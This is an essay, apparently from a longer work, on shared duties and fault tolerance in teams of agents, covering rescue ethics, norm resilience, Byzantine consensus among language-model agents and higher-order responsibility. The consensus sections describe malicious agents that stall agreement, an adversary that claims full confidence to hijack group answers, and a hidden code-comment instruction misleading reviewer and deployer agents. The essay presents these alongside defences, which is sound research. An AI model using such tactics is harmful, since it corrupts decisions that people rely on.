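Deciding whether an implementation exists can also be slow. Alechina and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case. It is easy when the order of steps is fixed and all agents make the same simple offer, as the swimmers do. The program then only has to check that no step needs more agents than there are, and that the offers add up to enough. A large team of specialists with varied offers might do better to prepare replacement plans in advance.

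### Informing, replacing and taking over

Researchers have also built a team that runs on duties of this kind. Van Diggelen, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Implementing Collective Obligations in Human-Agent Teams using KAoS Policies*, simulated a Mars mission with five astronauts and two rovers, which had a collective obligation to keep the crew safe. The main policies were:

- The leader adopts the team's collective obligations as its own.
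- A member who notices that a collective obligation has come into force notifies the leader.
- If there is no leader, a member who is able to fulfil the obligation becomes leader.
- If there is no leader and the member who notices is not able to fulfil it, that member notifies the whole team.

A central directory accepts only one leader at a time. In the test, the astronaut Benny's spacesuit failed and Brenda noticed. When the team had a leader, Herman, she told him, and he asked a rover to fetch Benny, one astronaut to operate on him and another to nurse him. When the team had no leader, Brenda told everyone, and Anne became leader and offered the three tasks to the whole team.

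This covers a missing leader but not a missing rover. Agents only have to report when they finish a task, so if a rover breaks down on the way, it sends no report and Herman keeps waiting. Van Diggelen and colleagues left the handling of failed plans to future work, in which leaders would monitor progress and members would report failures. For the swimmers, the equivalent would be to require each one to report by a set time, whether or not the task is done, and to require the leader to treat a missing report as a failure and divide the work again.

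### Must the others do more?

In Peter Singer's version of the problem, ten children are drowning in a pond and ten adults are on the shore, each able to save all ten. Nine of the adults leave. In *Partial Compliance Theory*, Kugelberg and Stemplowska distinguish two views of what the last adult must do. On one view, the last adult should save all ten children, whether the other nine walked away or were blocked by a fallen tree. People who judge actions purely by their consequences can accept this, and so can others if the burden on the rescuer is reasonable. On the "fair share" view, other people's failures can change what someone has to do, but cannot require that person to bear more than their fair share of the burden.

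The philosopher Liam Murphy defends fair shares by distinguishing two kinds of duty. Each person has a duty not to harm others, whatever anyone else does. The duty to help is shared by everyone who can help, and each person owes only a fair share of it. On this view, Ada still owes only two rescues after Cleo refuses.

Kugelberg and Stemplowska reply that even if the duty belongs to the group, the group can divide it again. After Cleo leaves, the duty to save six children falls on two people, who must each save three. Murphy has to fix the shares at a particular moment, but any choice of moment looks arbitrary if one adult reaches the pond at 10.05 and another 20 seconds later. Shares must also be able to shrink, because if one adult effortlessly saves all ten children, the other nine can't each still owe a rescue.

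A defender of Murphy could answer that a fair share is a maximum, which may fall but not rise. This answer is consistent, but the collective nature of the duty no longer explains why the share can't rise. The defender would have to argue instead that it is unfair to make Ada do more because Cleo does less.

The blog post *fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008) answers that the people in need should not suffer for others' failures either, and that their suffering would be much worse. Finley agrees that Ada has a complaint about unfairness, but thinks it is against Cleo, not the rule that requires a third rescue. Cleo wrongs the children she should have saved, and she also wrongs Ada and Ben by leaving her share to them. If Ada and Ben each stop at two, Finley's view implies that they also wrong the remaining children, because Ada and Ben could each have saved one more.

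The unfairness might still limit how much Ada has to do. Finley mentions Horton's suggestion that the objection grows stronger as the extra work increases, but is inclined to agree with Karnein that the unfairness affects only what Cleo may owe Ada in compensation. Karnein's position seems right for a single emergency. Murphy himself thinks his principle may not apply to some special emergencies, though it would apply to repeated ones. If Cleo stays home every day and Ada has to go to the pond in her place, Ada's complaint is much stronger.

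Miller (2013), in *Taking up the slack*, asks what justice requires when several agents could avert a harm together and could divide the work fairly. He argues for fair shares because people who refuse to help, unlike fallen trees, are moral agents responsible for their failure, so it would be wrong to pass their burden to those who complied. He accepts that in pond cases the others have a humanitarian obligation to step in, though not a duty of justice. Kugelberg and Stemplowska reply that people normally think they should help the victims of wrongdoing, even though the wrongdoer is responsible. The result was similar in the logic of monitoring, where Ada got the task but Cleo remained accountable.

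L. Jonathan Cohen raises a more practical worry. If everyone knows that others must take up the slack, anyone tempted to do nothing can reason that the children will be saved anyway. Finley answers that "expecting" others to help has two meanings. Cleo may predict that Ada will save a third child, but fairness still requires Cleo to save two, so the prediction doesn't excuse her. Finley admits that this shows only that Cleo acts wrongly and doesn't make her less tempted.

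Blame is harder to assign when two people refuse. Suppose Ben stays on the shore too, and Ada saves three children. Ben could say that he added nothing to Ada's burden, because even with his help, he and Ada would have had to save three each. Cleo could say the same. If we blamed only someone whose help alone would have lightened Ada's load, we would excuse both. Finley blames both, because each had a fair opportunity to help and ignored good reasons to do so, and their failures together were enough to burden Ada.

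Finley supports this with a case in which a poisoned man needs two ingredients, held by different people and each useless without the other. If one holder offers hers and begs the other to do the same, only the one who refuses is responsible for the death. If neither is willing to give theirs up, both are responsible. For a team of agents, this is a reason to record offers of help as well as completed tasks.

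### When the extra work costs the helper nothing

These philosophers wrote about people and states. Their arguments apply to software agents only by inference, and that inference assumes that the agents have no interests that extra work could harm.

The argument from fairness then loses most of its force, because a third rescue imposes no burden on the agent that performs it. If Murphy's fixed shares rest on fairness, they lose their main support too. Kugelberg and Stemplowska note that even for people, unfairness is unlikely to cancel a duty to help when the need is very great and the burden small enough. "Do your share and stop" therefore looks like a bad default for software agents.

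People may still bear a burden, since the owner pays for the computing and other users may have to wait. If the agents belong to different companies, the owners face much the same dispute about fairness that European states had over rescues in the Mediterranean. Finley describes how Italy's navy, credited with rescuing some 200,000 people in a year, ran such an expensive programme that Italy asked the rest of the European Union to share the cost. Companies could settle this by having the agents complete the rescue first and the owner of the defaulting agent pay afterwards, which fits Karnein's view of where the unfairness belongs.

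Cohen's worry applies however large or small the burden on the helper. If the designers reward every agent whenever the team succeeds, an agent may learn to leave its work to the others. Miller's point about responsibility also still applies, because the owners need to know which agent failed even if the others repaired the damage. When one agent takes over another's task, the system should therefore always keep the record of which agent had it first.

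Some tasks should not pass to whichever agent is free. For example, the writer in the software team is not allowed to approve its own work, so it cannot take over a skipped review, even if it could do the review easily. A fallback duty should therefore name the agents that may take over.

Limits on ability also remain. An agent that never tires may still do each job worse when it has more of them. Each swimmer can save at most three children, so if Ben and Cleo both refuse, three children will drown even if Ada does everything she can.

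## Shared printers and groups of language models: how many agents may fail

If the remaining swimmers do the extra work, the rescue of the six children still succeeds when one swimmer refuses but fails when two do, so its resilience is 1. If everyone stops at a fair share of two children, the rescue fails after one refusal, so its resilience is 0. Ågotnes and colleagues show how designers can calculate this number for a set of norms before any agent has failed.

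### Norms as deleted transitions

They model a system as a graph. Each point is a state, a complete description of the system at a given moment. Each arrow is a transition from one state to another, labelled with the agent whose action causes it. Only one agent acts at a time.

A norm is a set of forbidden transitions. It must permit at least one transition out of every state, so that agents who obey it can always act. The designers also choose an objective, a statement about the paths through the graph, such as "whatever happens, the tank never overflows".

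The designers test a norm by deleting every transition it forbids and checking whether the objective holds in the remaining graph. If it does, the norm is effective. When only some agents obey, the designers delete only the transitions forbidden to those agents, because the others may still make forbidden transitions.

This gives two ways for a coalition, meaning any subset of the agents, to matter:

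- A coalition is sufficient if the norm is effective whenever all its members comply, whoever else does or doesn't.
- A coalition is necessary if the norm is never effective unless all its members comply.

### One printer, two scanners and three PCs

In the main example, four agents at a conference share one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Each agent's task requires certain devices at the same time.

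| Agent | Devices it needs together |
|---|---|
| *a* | Printer and PC |
| *b* | Printer and scanner |
| *c* | Scanner and PC |
| *d* | Scanner |

The agents take turns in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*. The example assumes that no agent holds two devices of the same type, takes one it doesn't need, takes more than one new device per turn, or passes up a useful device that is free. The norm under study also requires an agent holding everything it needs to release all of it on its next turn. The objective is for every agent to repeatedly hold all the devices it needs, however long the system runs.

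If either *a* or *b* ignores the rule, it can keep the printer forever, and the other will never get it. The coalition of *a* and *b* is therefore necessary, but it isn't sufficient. Suppose *a* takes a PC, *b* takes the printer, and *c* and *d* take a scanner each. If *c* and *d* never let go, *b* waits for a scanner forever. The rule applies only to an agent that has everything it needs, so *b* may keep the printer while it waits, and *a* waits forever too.

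One more compliant agent solves this. If *c* complies as well, *d* can keep one scanner, but *b* and *c* take turns using the other. They can't all be waiting for one another, because there are three PCs and only two agents need one. An agent that lacks only a PC can always get one, finish, and release everything.

| Agents that comply | Is the objective met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All four | Yes | Every device becomes free again |
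| *a*, *b* and *c* | Yes | *d* can keep only one scanner |
| *a*, *b* and *d* | Yes | *c* can keep only one scanner and one PC |
| *a*, *c* and *d* | No | *b* can keep the printer |
| *b*, *c* and *d* | No | *a* can keep the printer |
| *a* and *b* | No | *c* and *d* can keep both scanners |

Three compliant agents can be enough, but only if they include *a* and *b*. Ågotnes and colleagues call a norm k-sufficient if it is effective whenever at least k agents comply, whichever agents those are. This norm is 4-sufficient but not 3-sufficient. Resilience is the total number of agents minus the smallest k for which the norm is k-sufficient, so here it is 4 − 4 = 0. The system could survive a failure by *c* or by *d*, but a resilience of 1 would require it to survive a failure by any one agent.

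If *a* leaves, only *b* still needs the printer, and the three remaining agents share two scanners. One of them can keep a scanner forever while the other two share the second, but two hoarders would take both. Any two compliant agents are therefore enough, so the resilience is 3 − 2 = 1. In another variant, all four agents need only a PC. Two can hoard a PC each while the others share the third, so the resilience is 2.

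The rule about releasing devices is the same in all three cases, but the scarcity of the devices differs. A second printer would also raise the resilience of the original system from 0 to 1, because no single agent could then deprive another of a device it needs. Designers whose system cannot tolerate one failure should therefore consider changing the equipment as well as the rules.

They should also be careful about trimming the rules. Ågotnes and colleagues point out that when a norm forbids no more than the objective requires, every agent it restricts is necessary, so the norm cannot achieve the objective if any of them fails.

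### Which agents may fail

A single number cannot describe a system in which some failures matter more than others. Ågotnes and colleagues give the example of a plant that will not overheat if at least one sensor works and, in addition, either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works. They express such conditions with coalition predicates, which are formulas that are true of some coalitions and false of others. With S for the set of sensors, R for the set of relief valves and a for the shutdown, the condition is:

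nei(S) ∧ (nei(R) ∨ incl(a))

Here nei(S) means that the coalition contains at least one member of S, and incl(a) means that it contains a.

Suppose the plant has three sensors, two valves and one shutdown. It overheats if all three sensors fail, or if both valves and the shutdown fail, so its resilience is 2. But it can survive as many as four failures if they are two sensors and two of the other three components. Operators can also use the predicate to see which repair is urgent. After two sensors fail, they need to protect the last one, which they couldn't work out from the number 2 alone. Designers can describe any pattern of robustness with a predicate, in the worst case by listing every coalition that works, although the list may be extremely long.

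The same method shows how much a fallback duty helps the software team. Suppose the objective is that no unread code goes into service, and a tool blocks every change that the reviewer hasn't approved. If the deployer's only duty is to ship approved changes, the reviewer alone can defeat the objective by approving a change without reading it. With an added duty for the deployer to hold back any unread change, unread code goes into service only when both fail. The predicate is then "the reviewer or the deployer complies", and the resilience rises from 0 to 1.

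Resilience doesn't measure how likely the failures are, though. If the reviewer and the deployer run on the same model, one hidden instruction in a code comment might mislead both. A resilience of 1 then provides much less protection than it seems to.

### When more compliance makes things worse

Extra compliance can hurt objectives that require something to stay possible. It can't hurt objectives about what happens on every path, because it only removes paths, and a condition that holds on all of them still holds on those that remain.

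Ågotnes and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately odd objective, that *b* might never get its devices. The objective holds if only *b* complies, because *a* can keep the printer, but it fails if *a* and *c* comply too, because *b* then always gets its turn.

Suppose two operators can each undo a faulty release, but a norm forbids them to do so without a manager's consent. The objective is that somebody can always undo a release. When the manager is unreachable, this holds only if at least one operator is willing to break the norm. In the night-time data leak, the deployer could also help only by breaking the rule about approval.

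Such objectives also make a norm harder to check. To confirm that a coalition is sufficient, a program may have to examine every larger coalition too, and the number of these doubles with each additional agent. Ågotnes and colleagues prove that the problem is co-NP-complete in general. If someone finds a coalition that fails, a program can quickly verify that the answer is no, but no known method quickly rules out such a coalition in every case. Calculating resilience is just as hard.

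An objective about every path, such as "the tank never overflows", is easy to check for a given coalition. The program deletes the transitions forbidden to that coalition and tests the objective once, since further compliance can't break the objective. Designers can also test for a small resilience directly. With 50 agents, covering every pair that might fail takes 1,225 checks, while covering every group of ten takes more than ten billion.

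Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, finding a good norm is even harder than checking an existing one. Suppose the designers trust certain agents and want to know whether any norm would work whenever those agents comply. A program would have to search through the possible norms and, for each one, rule out all the ways it might fail.

### What the compliant agents should do next

When *a* keeps the printer, *b*'s only instruction is to keep waiting. Designers can use the model to identify which agents can defeat the objective, but they have to work out for themselves how the others should respond. They can add a response if the states record what has gone wrong. A norm may forbid different transitions in different states, so it can forbid the deployer from shipping in any state where the log contains no reading. They can then use the method to test whether this fallback works.

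In *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, the longer version published in 2009, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge say they deliberately leave out sanctions, monitoring and changes to the norms while the system runs, so their results apply whatever arrangements a system has for these. But a deployer can hold back an unread change only if it learns that nobody read it, and their model doesn't show how it would learn this. The model also treats every failure to meet the objective alike, unlike the severity rankings for the sea guard.

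The model treats each agent as either compliant or non-compliant, so a reviewer that reads 99 out of 100 changes counts the same as one that reads none. The logic in the 2009 version can express that more agents start to comply after a number of steps, but not that an agent complies for a while and then stops. Ågotnes and colleagues compare their approach with a logic by French, McCabe-Dansted and Reynolds that counts forbidden steps instead of agents, and checks whether an objective still holds if a single forbidden step occurs. Counting steps seems better for reliable agents that occasionally make a mistake. Counting agents makes more sense for an agent that has crashed or that an attacker controls.

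### Byzantine faults and the one-third limit

A non-compliant agent may use any transition the graph gives it, so designers have to plan for the worst one. Researchers in distributed computing also plan for the worst when components exchange messages. A component with a Byzantine fault may behave in any way, including sending false messages, sending different messages to different recipients, and colluding with other faulty components. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who have to agree on a plan even though some may be traitors.

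Anand and Pappas (2026) state the classical result in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*. Suppose N agents can all send messages to one another and B of them are Byzantine. A procedure that guarantees exact agreement among the honest agents exists if and only if N ≥ 3B + 1, which means that fewer than one third of the agents may be Byzantine. Four agents can tolerate one Byzantine agent, and seven can tolerate two.

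Three agents cannot tolerate even one failure. Suppose the agents are a commander and two lieutenants. The first lieutenant is ordered to attack, but the second reports being ordered to retreat. Either the commander gave them different orders or the second lieutenant is lying, and the first cannot tell which. Signatures that nobody can forge would help, because the second lieutenant could not misreport a signed order.

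Below the limit, the theorem guarantees that a reliable procedure exists, though a particular group of agents may not follow one. Above the limit, every procedure is vulnerable to some attack, but not necessarily to every attack. The theorem also covers only the best possible procedure for one task, reaching agreement. Resilience depends on the particular norm and system, so four agents with one printer can have a resilience of 0 even though four generals can tolerate a traitor.

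### Language models that have to agree on a number

Two experiments with language models come close to the generals' problem. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50, and the group had to settle on one of these numbers. No number was better than any other. In each round, every agent sent its current proposal and a justification to all the others and then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

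The groups often failed even without malicious agents. In 600 runs with groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents, all the agents ended on a valid shared number in only 41.6% of runs. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. The success rate also fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 to 33.3% in groups of 16.

Adding one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones made agreement even rarer. The malicious agents mostly kept the group from finishing in time and rarely got it to stop on a wrong result. They did this even though, unlike the commander, they had to send every agent the same message.

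In runs with no malicious agents, mentioning in the instructions that some might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. This is a reason to tell agents what to do about a specific sign of failure, instead of telling them to be suspicious in general.

Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, and 15 honest agents. The classical limit would allow up to seven malicious agents alongside them. In one set of runs, with ten per setting, the honest agents agreed in seven of the ten when there were no malicious agents, one when there were two, and three when there were four. Allowing more rounds didn't reliably help.

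They then put a simple filter in front of each honest agent. If up to B agents may be malicious, the filter removes the B highest and B lowest numbers and passes the rest to the model. For example, if one agent may be malicious and the numbers are 2, 21, 23, 24 and 48, the model receives only 21, 23 and 24. With the filter, the honest agents agreed in all ten runs in both settings with malicious agents. The filter still worked when it was set for six malicious agents but there were only four, two or none, so designers need to know only an upper limit on the number of malicious agents.

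The filter kept working even beyond the one-third limit, but the malicious agents were easy to filter out. They didn't know about the filter, and their instructions were to pull the group towards the extremes, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a cleverer attacker could propose numbers within the honest agents' range.

These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones would probably agree more often. But the filter helped far more than extra rounds did, and it works the same way for any model it protects. It is a small example of regimentation, because it hides numbers from the agent so that the agent cannot give them weight.

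### Six malicious agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) got a much more optimistic result in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*. They report that groups of language models kept working with six malicious agents out of seven, whereas the classical limit is two. The agents answered ten school-level maths problems and ten harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*. They exchanged answers over several kinds of network and could revise their own.

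In the fully connected network, the group's final answer was right on nine of the ten maths problems and eight of the ten safety questions. By comparison, "traditional" agents, whose answers the researchers supplied directly, tolerated only two or three malicious agents. When the network's shape forced all messages through a malicious agent at the centre, the group was right on only one of the ten safety questions.

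However, the six "malicious" agents had the same instructions to be helpful as the honest one and were not trying to do harm. They were GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model than the honest agent, GPT-4o-mini. Zheng and colleagues chose questions on which the stronger model did well and the weaker one often failed.

On the maths problems, 63% of the individual answers in the fully connected network were right before the agents had exchanged anything. Even if the stronger model got every problem right, the six weaker agents must have been right more than half the time. The test therefore measured how well a group copes with weak members, which is useful to know but very different from how well it copes with traitors.

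Zheng and colleagues also proposed a method that gives more weight to confident agents. It has two steps:

1. Each agent adopts the answer of any neighbour that is more confident than it is.
2. The group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

One of the two ways of obtaining the confidence scores was to ask each agent how sure it was. In the fully connected network, this gave nine right answers out of ten on maths but only three out of ten on the safety questions. When the agents only exchanged answers, they got eight out of ten on the safety questions.

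The other was to train a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether its answer is right. The test of this method used two versions of Llama and different questions, on which only one of the seven agents started with the right answer. In the fully connected network, all seven ended with the right answer on every question. This is an impressive result, but the system needs access to every agent's internal activity, which somebody running a hostile agent is unlikely to provide honestly.

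### One liar that claims to be certain

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested the confidence method against an agent that lies about its confidence. Most of their groups had four strong agents, two weak but honest ones, and one adversary. The adversary sent a weak model's answer to an unrelated question and claimed a confidence of 1.0, the maximum.

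Under this method, every neighbour that is less than certain should adopt the adversary's answer, because no honest agent is more confident than the adversary. That answer should then have the highest average confidence. A majority against it wouldn't matter, because the number of agents giving each answer is used only to break ties.

Lee and colleagues propose that each agent should instead judge the answers it receives, ignoring how confident the senders claim to be. In every round, an agent solves the problem itself and gives each neighbour's answer a score between 0 and 1. It discards up to three of the lowest-scoring answers, provided they score below its own, and then reconsiders its answer in light of the rest.

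The table shows how often the strong agents were right before and after six rounds of discussion in fully connected networks. HMMT and AIME are competitions for talented school students. The HMMT test had four strong agents and three adversaries, and the other tests each had one adversary.

| Test | Strong model | Trusting claimed confidence | Judging answers oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hard maths problems | GPT-4o-mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
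| MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems | Qwen3-4B | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT 2025 | GPT-5.6-sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

A single lying agent was enough to make the confidence method fail, and using a much better model did not prevent this. GPT-5.6-sol could solve every HMMT problem alone, but the procedure made it give up its correct answers.

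Having each agent judge the answers itself prevented most of the damage. The strong agents improved only on MATH-500. In the other four tests, they would have done slightly better by ignoring the other agents. The weak agents benefited more. On MATH-500, for example, their accuracy rose from 42% to 55%.

This protection also requires many more calls to a model. Seven agents in six rounds need 91 calls for each question, compared with seven if each agent simply answers. The network must have enough connections that an agent still has at least one answer from another agent after discarding three.

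Lee and colleagues write that earlier approaches collapse, but they ran only the confidence method for comparison, and their attack targets agents' self-reported confidence. They also tested only one kind of adversary, which answers a different question from the one asked. An adversary that sent a plausible wrong solution would presumably be harder to catch.

### Whether an agent can check the answer

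None of these results contradicts the classical theorem, in which a lieutenant has no evidence about the order except what the others tell him. An agent with a maths problem can solve it independently, and if it gets the right answer, it can keep that answer even if all six other agents are lying, so the one-third limit doesn't apply. The number game gives the agents nothing to check, so they depend entirely on each other's messages.

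Zheng and colleagues used maths problems that an agent could redo, and their malicious agents were merely weak. Both features helped the group tolerate six malicious agents. Lee and colleagues also used questions with checkable answers but made one agent lie about its confidence. The confidence method failed because it relied on the agent's stated confidence instead of a check. Lee and colleagues' own method assumes that every question has a right answer that agents can recognise. They note that an overconfident agent may give low scores to correct answers and stay wrong.

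Many tasks fall in between, because an agent can judge the quality of the work but cannot prove it right. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) gives this judgment to separate agents. "Workers" answer a question, and "evaluators" score each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts. The system combines the scores using a geometric median, a kind of average that a few extreme scores barely affect. The method requires most evaluators to be honest.

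In one worked example, eight honest evaluators scored ten answers, one of them from a malicious worker. Jo and Park then added malicious evaluators, which gave full marks to the malicious answer and zero to all the others. The system still picked a correct answer with six malicious evaluators, but with seven it picked the malicious answer, although the honest evaluators were still in the majority.

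Jo and Park put the method's limit at six in this case, and warn that it is more vulnerable when honest evaluators disagree about the scores. The honest evaluators did disagree here, giving one correct answer marks from 52 to 100 out of 100. With only one malicious evaluator, a wrong answer ranked above two correct ones. The malicious answer was also easy to recognise, because the malicious workers inserted advertisements and changed numbers at random. This example covers a single question, so it does not establish how many malicious evaluators the method can generally withstand.

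In the software team, an approval, much like a claimed confidence of 1.0, is weak evidence when the reviewer is the agent that has failed. The deployer's duty to hold a change should therefore depend on something the deployer can check without trusting the reviewer, such as a log the reviewer cannot edit or tests the deployer runs itself. If several agents must agree on something none of them can check, such as which of two equally good releases goes first, the designers should give them a fixed procedure for agreeing and plan for fewer than a third of them to be faulty.

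## Factories and a polluted river: who answers for the failure

When more agents fail than a system's resilience allows, the system may miss its objective. Deciding who is responsible usually starts from the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the principle its best-known statement in 1969, though he was arguing against it. The principle must be made more precise when there are several agents, because what one of them could have achieved depends on what the others do.

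### Who could have saved the fish

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, read "could have done otherwise" strictly. An agent is counterfactually responsible for a bad outcome if it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. Their example, which builds on one by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, has factories beside a river. Each factory either dumps its stock of a pollutant or keeps it, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. Suppose factories A and B both dump:

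- If A has 20 kg and B has 10 kg, only A is counterfactually responsible. A could have saved the fish by not dumping. B could not, because A's 20 kg was enough to kill them.
- If each has 10 kg, both are responsible, since either could have kept the total below 15 kg.
- If each has 20 kg and they decide at the same time, neither is responsible. Holding back would not have guaranteed the fish's survival, because the other factory might still have dumped.

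The last case has a responsibility gap, which is the set of outcomes in which a norm is violated and no single agent is counterfactually responsible. If we write each outcome as a pair, with A's choice first and 1 for "dumps", the gap is {(1,0), (0,1), (1,1)}, which is every outcome in which the fish die. In (1,0), A is not counterfactually responsible because B might have dumped too. This is hard to accept as a verdict on blame, since A alone killed the fish.

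Now suppose B decides after A and knows what A has done.

| Does A dump? | Does B dump? | Responsible if they decide at once | Responsible if B decides second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Nobody | B |
| Yes | No | Nobody | Nobody |
| Yes | Yes | Nobody | Nobody |

When A has not dumped, B knows the fish will live unless B dumps. B can therefore guarantee their survival, and is responsible if it dumps. The gap shrinks to {(1,0), (1,1)}. An agent that acts later has fewer possibilities to guard against, so it can prevent more.

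Traffic law uses the same method. A "yield" sign requires one driver to decide second, after seeing what the other does, so that driver can always avoid a crash. The two drivers on the one-lane road had no rule about who decided first, so neither could rule out a collision. If they collided, nobody was counterfactually responsible.

Acting in order helps only if the later agent can find out what the earlier ones did. The deployer in the software team acts after the reviewer, but if the log doesn't record whether the reviewer opened the file, the deployer might as well be deciding at the same time as the reviewer, as neighbouring factories do.

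### Too few agents to blame, or too many

Counterfactual responsibility is also different from fault. A companion paper, *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025), describes an accident in which Naumov's uncle braked for a yellow light and a lorry hit his car from behind. The lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so in the paper's model the vehicles collide whenever the uncle brakes, whatever the lorry driver does. Only the uncle could have prevented the collision, by driving on, so only he is counterfactually responsible.

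But he was trying to obey the law. If the model began a minute earlier, when the lorry driver could presumably have left more room, the lorry driver would be responsible as well. Who is responsible depends on which choices the modeller includes, and a company that investigates its agents' failures also has to decide where to start.

The companion paper also treats the opposite of a gap, diffuse responsibility, as a defect. Responsibility is diffuse when several agents are counterfactually responsible for the same outcome, as with the two factories that have 10 kg each. Each can then blame the other, which the paper calls a "circle of blame". Designers can avoid both gaps and diffusion by letting one agent decide everything, but that defeats the purpose of a team.

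The right order can sometimes avoid both as well. Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition that requires each team to present a woman and a man in costumes of the same colour. Each owns a red, a white and a blue costume. They forget to coordinate, turn up in three different colours, and are disqualified.

| Order of choosing | Who is counterfactually responsible? |
|---|---|
| All at once | Nobody |
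| Ann, Bob, Charles | Bob and Charles |
| Bob, Charles, Ann | Ann |

If Ann chooses first, either man can match her, so both are responsible when neither does. If she chooses last, she can always match one of them, while neither man could have guaranteed a match, so she alone is responsible for a mismatch.

Making agents act in sequence cannot remove diffusion that exists when they all act at once, because an agent that could prevent the outcome without knowing the others' choices can still prevent it when it knows them. In the software team, faulty code goes into service only if the writer makes a mistake, the reviewer approves the code and the deployer ships it. If each of them could have prevented this, all three are counterfactually responsible, whatever order they act in.

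Having agents act in a fixed order doesn't always close a responsibility gap either. In many US states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it, and the board decides first. If the board refuses, the governor cannot overrule it. But the board could not have guaranteed clemency by agreeing, because the governor might have refused. So if the prisoner turns out to have been innocent, nobody is counterfactually responsible for the execution. The board is in the same position as factory A with its 20 kg.

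### Responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible

Factory A could not have guaranteed that the fish would live, but it could have guaranteed that somebody would be responsible if they died. If A had not polluted the river, only B could have killed the fish, and B would have been counterfactually responsible if it had. A therefore has what Jiang and Naumov call second-order responsibility. An agent has it if the outcome falls into the responsibility gap and the agent had a strategy that would have kept the outcome out of the gap, whatever the later agents did.

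A conference's programme committee is an everyday example. A member who does not review a paper assigned to them is responsible for the missing review. If nobody was assigned to the paper, there is a gap, and the committee's chair is second-order responsible for it. If the chair fell ill and nobody was assigned to stand in, there is a gap at the second order too.

With three factories, each holding 20 kg and acting in the order A, B, C, the orders of responsibility work out as follows.

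| What happens | First order | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only C dumps | C | – | – |
| A holds back and B dumps | Nobody | B | – |
| A dumps | Nobody | Nobody | A |

In the second row, C's choice makes no difference because B has already ensured that the fish will die. B could not have guaranteed their survival, since C might have dumped, but B could have guaranteed that C would be responsible for any deaths. B is therefore second-order responsible. In the third row, even B can no longer prevent a gap in responsibility. Only A could have prevented it, by leaving B and C in a position where one of them would be responsible.

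In this example, responsibility always falls on the first factory to dump, which seems right. Similarly, the first to fail is responsible when an urgent repair can go out tonight only if the writer, the reviewer and the deployer each do their part in turn. If the writer never delivers, nobody can be sure of getting the repair out, and the writer is third-order responsible. If the writer delivers but the reviewer doesn't, the reviewer is second-order responsible.

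The number of orders needed depends on the case. Suppose A has 20 kg but B and C have only 10 kg each. If A holds back and the other two dump, both B and C are counterfactually responsible, because either could have saved the fish. The gap contains only the outcomes in which A dumps, and A is second-order responsible for all of them, so the third order isn't needed.

Jiang and Naumov prove two general results about agents that each act once, in a fixed order, knowing all the earlier choices. The first is that with n agents, the n-th order gap is always empty if it was possible to satisfy the rule. This means that for every violation, at least one agent is responsible at order n or lower.

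The argument works backwards from the last agent. If every earlier agent has followed a sequence of choices that satisfies the rule, the last agent can still satisfy the rule, and is first-order responsible if it doesn't. The agent before it could have guaranteed either a good outcome or a responsible successor, so if neither comes about, that agent is responsible, at the second order at the latest. Repeating this step n times leads back to the first agent, which is responsible if the outcome is bad and no later agent is responsible.

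An earlier result by Qi Shi covers agents that may act several times. Applied to this simpler setting with n agents, it guarantees an empty gap only at order 2ⁿ − 1. For ten agents, that is order 1,023 instead of order 10.

The second result concerns the work of checking whether a particular system has a gap. Deciding whether responsibility up to order d always finds somebody is Π₂d₊₁-complete, where 2d + 1 counts the alternations between "for every" and "there is". For first-order responsibility, the designers have to establish that:

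1. for every combination of actions that breaks the rule,
2. there is an agent with an alternative action such that,
3. for every choice by the later agents, the rule holds.

That makes three alternations, and each further order adds two. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any with the same number of alternations, and computer scientists believe that each additional alternation makes the hardest problems harder. The difficulty hardly matters for three factories, because a program can check all eight outcomes, but thirty agents with two options each have more than a billion outcomes.

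Checking for diffusion is easier than checking for gaps (Π₂ instead of Π₃). Jiang and Naumov found, to their surprise, that checking for both defects together is also Π₂-complete. Checking that every failure has exactly one responsible agent is therefore easier than checking that it has at least one.

Some agent is always responsible for a violation, but in a long chain that may be only the first agent, at the twentieth order, and a court or a company would probably do little with such a finding. The test also measures only what an agent could have guaranteed. If A and B both dump 20 kg, B is not responsible at any order, because the fish were already certain to die before it acted, but B has still violated its own duty not to dump. A team should record such violations separately, or every agent that acts after a failure could neglect its duties without consequence.

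### Blaming a group or dividing the blame

An older way to close the gap is to hold groups responsible. Under the standard definition, the responsible group is the smallest one that could have prevented the outcome by acting together. Suppose A holds back while B and C each dump 20 kg. Neither B nor C could have saved the fish alone, but they could have agreed not to dump, so they are responsible as a group.

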